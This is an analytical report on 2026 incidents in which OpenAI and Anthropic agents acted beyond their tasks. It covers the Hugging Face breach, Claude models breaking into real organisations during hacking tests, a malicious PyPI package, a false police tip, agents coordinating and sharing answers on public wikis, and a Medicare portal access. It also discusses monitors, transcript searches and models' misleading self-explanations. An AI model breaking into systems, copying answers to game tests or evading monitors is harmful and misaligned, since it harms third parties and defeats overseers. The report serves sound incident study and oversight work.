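OpenAI first disclosed its role on July 21, writing that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was true of the July 19 alert, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The Record pointed out that the statement did not give the time between the agents' first access and their detection.

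On July 25, Reuters cited people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, carried by The Standard). The sources also described earlier warning signs, including notes in which an agent explained how others could escape OpenAI's restrictions. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

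OpenAI's report a month later supported the article's main point but differed on some details. Reuters wrote that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20, whereas OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17. Reuters also mostly described a single agent, although hundreds took part. If these are the inaccuracies the spokeswoman had in mind, they do not weaken the finding that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it ended.

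Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation, a nonprofit, asked Reuters whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had known what it was doing and been unable to contain it. She found both possibilities equally alarming. The evidence suggests that the agent was unattended during the breach itself. Neither possibility describes the June decision to let the run continue.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised the whole industry. In a Reuters passage quoted by the blog Pixel Envy, he said the people who build these tools are not keeping up with what it takes to develop them responsibly. OpenAI's account fits this criticism in one respect, because the company had built monitors that could read agents' reasoning but had not connected them to the evaluations in which its most persistent model was practising attacks.

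Fortune's article on the August reports, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes commentators who asked why OpenAI had not stopped the evaluation and paused training when it first found the message board. It also reports that many of the attacking agents disappeared partway through, and that the outside investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended their runs without knowing what they were doing. If so, OpenAI interrupted the attack by accident. Fortune credits the interruption with allowing Hugging Face to overcome the attack, while OpenAI's July statement credits Hugging Face's security team; both may have helped. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident around the time the reports appeared, according to Axios.

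OpenAI says, in part, that its evaluation settings differed from those of its products. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents also lacked the instructions and action-by-action review that customers' agents get. In preliminary tests after the incident, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with production software and instructions. OpenAI also ran its review system on some of the July transcripts and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

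This matters to customers wondering whether the product they use might do the same thing. It answers the criticism of OpenAI's oversight less well, because the company chose the settings and so had reason to watch these runs more closely than others. A hundredfold reduction also does not make such behaviour negligible at this scale, since it would leave seven of the 700 agents in the attack. The true number could be higher or lower, because many of the agents joined only after reading what others had posted, and with fewer agents posting there might have been no attack to join.

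OpenAI also claims that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." METR's review did not cover this claim. After the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise the types of behaviour involved, so the July transcripts are a favourable test. OpenAI does not report a false alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym agent would have caught this one too, but staff would soon have started ignoring the pages.

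The claim is nevertheless plausible, because the agents wrote so openly about their plans, and it is fairly modest. The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so the monitor would have had to send a page before 04:38 on July 10 to give more than a day's warning. Agents had been on the internet since 00:06 on July 8, so the monitor could have taken 52 hours to react and still met that deadline.

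Paging someone would have prevented the breach only if that person had stopped the run. On June 27, staff investigated an alert about the same evaluation and let the evaluation continue. On July 19, they decided to stop it but took more than five hours to begin doing so. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To let the evaluation continue under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed evidence that the agents were harmless, but they had found a message board and a route through the network.

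## Tests on partners' machines and the search through old transcripts, July to October 2026

OpenAI ran its July evaluations on its own machines, so one company had all the records. In other tests, the developer supplies the model and an outside firm supplies the computers the model is supposed to attack. Each company has part of the record and may assume that the other is watching. On July 23 and 24, just after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found this problem in its own tests. Three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while taking hacking tests built by a partner, Irregular. The earliest cases dated from April.

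### What each side can see

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that partners offer the company more varied tests than it could build alone, as well as an independent assessment of its models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag".

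In a typical arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the transcript. The partner builds the fictional company's machines and the network around them, so it has the network log and is best placed to know which connections are open. Suppose the developer asks for a "closed" environment. The partner takes "closed" to mean that the set of targets is fixed, and leaves an internet connection open because an earlier client needed it to download software. The developer then writes in the prompt that the model has no internet access. Both companies think they have done what they agreed, and neither has a reason to check the other's work.

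That example is invented, and Anthropic gives less detail about its real misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July.

Besides the misunderstanding about the network, the other cause was a lack of monitoring, which is why nobody noticed the break-ins for up to three months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic acknowledges that its work on monitoring had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

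Either company could have caught the problem from its own records. Irregular's network logs should have shown connections to outside addresses, and Anthropic's transcripts contained the replies from real websites. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone checking once an hour would have had time to act.

### Three break-ins

In the most harmful case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real business whose name resembled the fictional target's. It did so in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package in the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the remaining case, a research model broke into one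 company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic did not intend this model for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

PyPI's automatic security systems removed the malicious package. Anthropic had the full transcript but learned about the package only during its review, which began on Thursday, July 23. It stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

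Anthropic found its incidents through its own review before any victim complained, and it contrasts this with OpenAI's case. But OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review. The April transcripts had been available for about three months before anyone looked for break-ins in them, and a two-day search then found them.

### The first search and the missing batch

The July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Six involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. If a company reviews a random share q of its runs, its chance of picking at least one of n bad runs is

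1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A 10% sample would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and a 10% chance of including an incident confined to a single run, such as the one with the PyPI package. A company can use a small sample to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but to be 95% sure of catching a single bad run, it has to review 95% of all runs.

Anthropic therefore needed to search everything relevant, and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It used an agentic search, in which AI agents decide what to look for and which files to open. Anthropic reports in its September 9 assessment that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, which was going to review the incidents. When Anthropic scanned these transcripts, it found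 a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems.

The search covered only runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. But the company had been wrong about which tests had internet access, and that mistake had led to the incidents. The search left out the January incident, so even a perfect reading of the transcripts it covered could not have found it.

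When Anthropic prepared transcripts for METR, it got a second list to compare with the first, much as a developer might compare its register of workloads with its scheduler's list. The discovery was partly luck, because Anthropic was not preparing the transcripts to test its earlier search. A company planning such a search can make the comparison deliberately by starting with the scheduler's list of every evaluation run and requiring a transcript for each one, whether or not anyone thinks the run had internet access.

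### Scanning 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as it had searched in July. The search covered all the transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

In the new search, software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged, 1.9% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

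The cheap first stage makes a search of this size affordable. If Claude costs 50 cents per transcript, reading 9.2 million would cost $4.6 million and reading all 481 million about $240 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and that almost no other developer could afford to find out this way. This is a reasonable worry about smaller developers, although they also have fewer transcripts to search.

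Claude never read the other 98.1%. If a transcript broke off early, or the software around the agent shortened a reply and removed the address, the first stage could have missed the transcript, and a better reader in the second stage would not have caught it.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is good evidence that it isn't very poor but weak evidence that it misses almost nothing. If a search catches a share s of serious incidents, and its successes are independent, its chance of catching all four is s⁴. A search that misses one incident in five would still catch all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), and one that misses half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four cases looked like when it designed the search, which probably made them easier to find than unknown ones. A better test would be to have a separate team hide a few hundred realistic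 made-up incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

Some activity may leave no useful record, or only one that nobody thinks to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Dangerous requests could be found only in the raw transcripts. Anyone who looked for flagged conversations from these platforms would have found none, and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

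If a partner uses its own agent software, the developer may not have complete transcripts, as with any API customer. The developer then has to ask the partner to search its own records, which the partner may not have kept.

### What the models' reasoning did not settle

Developers can find an incident quickly and still explain it incorrectly. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to faulty test arrangements. The models had regularly written in their reasoning that the internet around them was part of a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

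By then Anthropic had rerun the models from particular points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when given clearer evidence that the targets were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the business was real but had assumed that attacking it was allowed. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

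Anthropic also became less confident about the encouraging part of its July report, in which the research model stopped by itself. The model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

So a transcript is a much better record of what an agent did than of why. This affects automatic monitors too, because many of them read an agent's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that review reasoning after a run caught every case except Mythos 5's, which they missed because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A separate set of monitors that can block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's tests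 of its own new monitors, used only known incidents.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR's investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, whereas METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, which also chose the dates their review covered. The wider access matters because Anthropic's own choice of transcripts led it to miss the January incident.

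### The false police tip

Nineteen days after publishing its assessment, on September 28, Anthropic discovered that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

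Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the tip, in which the sender claimed to remember someone near a street named on the page who matched a description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The company thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

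The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, nine days after the company discovered it. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so faster detection could have shortened the delay much more than faster reporting.

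The police could hardly have found the source themselves, because the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank and the submission looked like any other spam the website received. If the agent had carried one of the identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed, the police would have known which company to contact.

Anthropic published the case on October 9 in a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the behaviour into four categories: running commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers these cases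 much less severe than the four break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

The September search had reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity". The October findings are consistent with that, but they show how much the phrase can leave out. Web addresses are a much less useful warning sign in tests like the Philadelphia one, where the model was supposed to visit websites, because every transcript contains them. Detection in such tests depends almost entirely on the second stage, which has to decide whether an ordinary-looking action was one the model should have taken.

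Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the tip and told police that it had added a further validation step for future tests. According to Search Engine Journal, it also extended its cutoff of live internet access to cover all internal evaluations. The cutoff makes it harder to prepare models that will browse the web for customers, because they need practice and testing on something like the web. Developers can use copies of websites, but these are not always reliable. In one of the October cases, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or was closed by the model by accident. Without live internet access, the model would only have received an error message.

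The cutoff applies only to evaluations, and at least one of the October cases happened outside them. A company researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. Staff often need agents with internet access for such work, so Anthropic will have to rely more on monitoring it.

### A test with the internet switched on

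The UK's AISI learned of an incident in its own tests much sooner. In July 2026, during one of its hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic, the attack failed. AISI reported the incident publicly on August 4, at most 34 days after the attack.

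| Case | Act | Discovery | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182 to 242 days |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed on July 30 | April 2026 | July 24 | 85 to 114 days |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Mythos 5 attacks a GitHub project in AISI's test | July 2026 | By August 4 | 34 days at most |

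Anthropic's staff mistakenly thought that their models could not reach the internet. AISI had deliberately given its model internet access, so it presumably had more reason to check what the model was doing online. The comparison is rough, because AISI is a government institute that runs fewer tests and so has less to read, and one incident is weak evidence of how quickly it would find the next.

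AISI and Anthropic published further analysis on October 23. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point before the attack, the model began the attack again in 83% of runs. The rate for three other models was between 0 and 13%. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and continued anyway.

This case makes it harder to blame the summer's incidents on one partner's mistake. The Next Web called Anthropic's four break-ins a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures, because all four happened in tests built by the same partner. They required an open connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. But AISI left its connection open on purpose, and the same model still attacked someone outside the test.

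Partners can nevertheless spread a mistake from one developer to another. Over the summer, The Next Web reported on three breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor, and it also mentioned a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Each developer can search only its own transcripts, so a vendor that works for several of them may be the only one able to see that the same faulty network has affected them all, and only if it checks. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the July review and was also conducting its own investigation.

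Evaluators have begun to check their past work. On August 31, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan also seemed complete until the company found the missing batch.

### New rules for partners

Anthropic paused external evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities after the July incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The test environment should normally have no outside connection except to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted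 area.

Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution. In at least two of the three incidents disclosed in July, the models had trouble reaching the intended target before they turned to real ones. OpenAI's agents had similarly concentrated on tasks that none of its models had solved. Quickly checking that the target is online therefore improves safety as well as helping to avoid a wasted test.

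Prompts must now specify which systems the model may attack and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still makes sense, but the statement is false and gives the model a reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the exercise.

Finally, the partner has to run a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the permitted area, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. This lets one observer see all of these records during the run, which neither company had arranged before.

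The developer still depends on its partner to do these things, but it can check some of them directly. For example, before an evaluation begins, the developer can have a program in the partner's environment request a web page from a server the developer controls. If the request arrives, the environment has an internet connection, regardless of what is written in the contract or the prompt. If nothing arrives, the developer has ruled out only that route, so it would need to try others and repeat the test whenever the partner changed the network.

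## Agent activity that outsiders found first, May to November 2026

In 2026, several website owners had AI agents on their sites for weeks without knowing whose they were. A developer and its testing partner can compare their records, but the owner of an ordinary website has no such arrangement with an AI company. Much of what the public has learned about these agents comes from volunteers who searched the web for messages the agents had left.

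### The messages on DseWiki

On May 24, 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers that anyone could edit. The site is about 25 years old, and people had edited it only about 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on September 4 by Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and three other researchers, reconstructs what happened, mostly from DseWiki's edit history.

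The agents were apparently working on timed research tasks, each with about five questions to answer from the web. They were supposed to read websites but not write on them, yet they began posting lists of useful links. From June 16, they addressed one another directly and shared their answers, so an agent could get a question right by copying. The researchers don't know whether the tasks were part of training or an evaluation. In an evaluation, the copying would have made the model look better at research than it was, and in training, the model could have been rewarded for cheating.

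Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first clean-up by a human moderator to June 2. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that later that month, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day for five days while the agents created about 400 a day, which would have left the site with some 1,500 extra pages. Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own links and the administrator restored it.

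The wiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, so the researchers could see who else had visited. Addresses connected with OpenAI first appeared on June 21. The agents stopped editing the next day, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. On June 26, the site received visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. Agents returned only on July 1 and 2, when they made a few last edits on a different topic.

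Von Arx and her colleagues concluded that someone at OpenAI had found the messages and stopped the agents. The test could also have reached its planned end, but ending a day after the first visit would be quite a coincidence. If the researchers are right, OpenAI took 28 days from the first post to find the messages. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16, and the researchers found roughly 18,000 posts in all, so finding the wiki a week earlier would have prevented most of them.

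The researchers think these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to read the web, while the attacking agents were supposed to have no internet access. When OpenAI's on-call staff found the hacking agents' message board on June 27 and let their run continue, other people at the company had apparently known about DseWiki for six days. Two separate groups of agents had developed the same habit, which was a stronger warning than either case alone.

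### What OpenAI knew and what it disclosed

OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki that summer. Neither its August report on the Hugging Face breach nor METR's report explicitly mentions it. METR's investigators had little chance of finding it, because OpenAI set their review period to begin on June 26, four days after the main activity on DseWiki ended. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* reports that Von Arx's group discovered the messages in late August while searching the internet for other agents after the breach.

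Reuters reported on September 4, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the breach. Its unnamed sources also said that some investigators wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson said that claims about the legal team discouraging an investigation were false. As Willison points out, that denial is narrow, and it does not address when officials learned of the incident.

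The first visit from an OpenAI address came 75 days before the researchers' report, which is longer than "weeks" suggests. The two accounts could both be true if staff close to the tests knew in June and senior people found out only after the July breach. OpenAI has not given a date that would settle this.

OpenAI responded on Saturday, September 5. The German news agency dpa reports in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that the company confirmed the agents were its own but did not address the details. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the full statement. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, as a research question to discuss in publications. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and says it disclosed the breach a day after starting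 to work with the victim. OpenAI did not announce the wiki case separately because it considered the case "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". It promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

This explanation has some merit. OpenAI had already published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways, including the model that posted its contest result on GitHub, and another example may add little for a researcher studying what models tend to do. But website owners need to know when something has happened on their own sites, and they can't learn that from a general description of a model's behaviour. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

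OpenAI did inform at least one authority. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before September 4, European officials knew about the case before the public and the site's host did. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases.

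### How strong the evidence was

Before OpenAI confirmed anything, the researchers had to work out from the outside whose agents these were. Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* reports that 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The researchers could also compare what the agents wrote and when they were active.

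| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | The agents ran in a data centre that OpenAI could have been using | Azure has a great many other customers |
| Account names | The agents had some reason to associate themselves with OpenAI | Anyone can type any name |
| Content | Many agents were doing the same kind of timed task | Only the developer has the original tasks to compare |
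| Timing | Someone at OpenAI looked at the site just before the edits stopped | People may visit a site because of somebody else's agents |

A rough calculation shows how far the addresses go by themselves. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the agents belonged to OpenAI or to somebody else. Suppose also that 98.5% of OpenAI's agents would post from Azure, and that 20% of anyone else's would. After seeing a typical edit from an Azure address, the investigator should put the probability of OpenAI at

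0.985 ÷ (0.985 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83,

or 83%. The 20% is an assumption, and checking thousands more edits would not push the figure much higher, because a single operator's agents will usually all come from the same cloud.

The names are fairly good evidence, although a prankster could have chosen them. A prankster would have had little reason to write thousands of posts about statistics questions on DseWiki, which had few readers and about two edits a year. Still, the agents wrote both the names and the content, so someone able to fake one could fake the other. The addresses and visits are harder to forge because the site's own server recorded them, so they are a useful check on the rest.

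The visits are better evidence of what OpenAI knew than of where the agents came from, because an employee might look at a site after hearing that somebody else's agents were there. But that employee could not normally make them stop. Together the four kinds of evidence made a strong case that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI then confirmed it. The confirmation did not establish what the agents had been trying to do. The researchers had only the posts, and they pointed out that the agents' chains of thought, which only OpenAI has, would probably explain much more.

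The same evidence was less useful to the administrator, who needed it first. In June, the administrator saw a flood of unwanted pages from accounts with odd names. Even a correct guess that they came from OpenAI would not have told the administrator which run was responsible or whom to call. An agent identifier attached to each request by OpenAI's software might have helped, though agents that posted where they were forbidden to would probably not have carried one.

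### More websites and different counts

After the researchers published their data, other people could search for the same phrases elsewhere, and within days six individuals or groups had found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman reported these findings for Reuters on September 9 in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Most of the six had matched strings on DseWiki to identical strings posted elsewhere around the same time, or had searched for the same usernames or obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa.

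An exact match between random strings on two sites can be very strong evidence that the same group of agents used both. There are 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible strings of ten letters and digits, so two unrelated agents would almost never produce the same random one. A shared question is weaker evidence, because students and other companies' agents also look up cancer statistics. A match from June is stronger evidence than one from after September 4, because in June outsiders could not yet have copied the string from the researchers' data.

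The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal pages of two Polish technology workers, and link-shortening services at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July. At Vanderbilt, they requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, which left their queries in a public log, along with somebody's access key for an FBI crime statistics site. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private database.

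The groups' totals differed. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least ten sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 that nobody had reported before, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Nolan's article, published the same day, refers to at least 12. Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed on more than ten. The totals probably differ partly because the groups required different amounts of evidence to include a site, and partly because they defined a site differently. For example, Leitner's six wikis could count as six sites or as one host.

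Statisticians have a way to estimate how many items two searches have both missed. If one group finds n₁ sites, another finds n₂ and m sites are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

If the lists of 18 and 23 sites had 12 in common, the estimate would be 18 × 23 ÷ 12 ≈ 35 sites, while the two lists together would contain 29. The 12 is only an illustration because the true overlap is not public. The formula also assumes independent searches, but many of these began with the same phrases from DseWiki. Such searches find the same easy cases, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Both searches can also miss sites that don't keep old versions of their pages. Wikis do keep them, which is why the researchers could read messages that the administrator had deleted, but many other sites keep nothing. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

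In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later examined the public records of a service that opens web pages to check them for threats. They found agents using it to reach other sites from at least March 6, more than two months before the first posts on DseWiki. They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They grade their evidence by confidence and link only some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. Possible traces date from November 2025, but these are among the less certain findings.

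UNCTADstat, a UN statistics platform, received more than 16,000 scans between April 13 and June 19, or about 240 a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports that the independent researcher Rowan Howard-Jones considered it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the scanning agents, partly because of labels such as CHATGPTTEST1. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

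The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has its own security staff and investigated its sites. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that agents made without the approval its rules require for bots, almost all of them on test pages that ordinary readers don't see. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool, and made millions of automated requests for data. The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate.

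The heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of Wikimedia's data services in May. The foundation published this on October 5, about five months later. Its engineers would have seen the load at the time, but busy websites get a lot of automated traffic, and in May nobody outside OpenAI had a reason to look for its agents. The foundation had its own logs and staff, yet it writes only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, and it complains about how much effort the attribution took. The owner of a small hobby site would probably not have managed even a tentative attribution.

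### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was reviewing its agents' activity more widely and had so far found nothing else as serious or extensive as the Hugging Face breach. Nothing outsiders have found contradicts this. Posting answers on an old wiki is much less serious than running code on another company's servers, and Reuters described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. But OpenAI's finding depends on how much it had searched, which it did not specify in its statement, and on its own judgment of severity.

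By mid-September, the review of several months of logs had turned up roughly two dozen incidents. OpenAI also found that agents had sent 53 images from users to image-hosting sites. Volunteers searching old wikis would probably not have discovered these uploads, because the images would have looked like any of the enormous number of others on those sites. Only OpenAI's records could connect an image to the user it came from and the agent that uploaded it.

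The two kinds of search therefore complement each other. Volunteers can find activity that left public traces, including activity the developer missed or chose not to mention. The developer can find uploads, private messages and failed attempts that left none, if it kept the records and knows what to look for. Each search can also help the other. For example, the developer can look up a date and a username from a wiki in its transcripts, much as Hugging Face's record of the July attack helped OpenAI connect the attack to an incident of its own.

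OpenAI continued searching its 50 petabytes of data into the autumn, by which time it was notifying more than 100 organisations. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier count of two dozen incidents, because one incident can affect many organisations, and OpenAI may also notify an organisation about activity too minor to count as an incident. Still, it suggests that the earlier count was far from a complete picture of who had been affected.

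### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the government found out from an email, and links to the site's earlier coverage of the case. A parliamentary hearing followed on October 6, 110 days after the agent got in.

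OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the access. It took 44 to 74 days to discover what had happened and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on which day in August it made the discovery. Faster reporting would have made little difference to the false police tip in Philadelphia, but it might have saved more than a month in the Australian case.

During the second delay, OpenAI knew something about a government system that the government did not. The portal's operators need to check what the agent reached and whether the way in is still open. They also need their own logs from June, which they may not keep indefinitely. A developer may reasonably want to check a finding before alarming a government, and finding the right contact can take time. But a short first warning, with details to follow, would have let the operators preserve their records.

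When OpenAI said on September 9 that nothing else matched Hugging Face in severity, it already knew about the Medicare case. The Australian government received notice only the next day. OpenAI's statement may still have been true, but the public, and perhaps the Australian government, could not have judged it without knowing what OpenAI was comparing.

### Epoch AI and its unidentified visitors

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI noticed agents on its website the day they appeared and exchanged messages with them, but could not establish which model they ran on. Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Another research company, Trajectory Labs, was testing how agents behave when their task is impossible. It asked the agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them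 never to give up.

On October 20, about 40 of these agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrator passwords and private test logs. Both organisations later published accounts, which TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* summarises. Epoch noticed the activity and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. It also added a decoy address to its site to attract and record requests. In three hours, it logged 36,411 requests to the decoy, or more than three per second, and received 487 messages.

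The messages did little to help identify the agents. Some agents signed with the names of real Epoch employees, and others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the data. Epoch would have had no good reason to trust their answers if it had asked which model they were. Even an honest model can be wrong about its own name or version, because it knows these only from its training text and its operator's instructions. Epoch could have compared the agents' writing with samples from known models, but instructions change a model's style, and one company's models often write alike.

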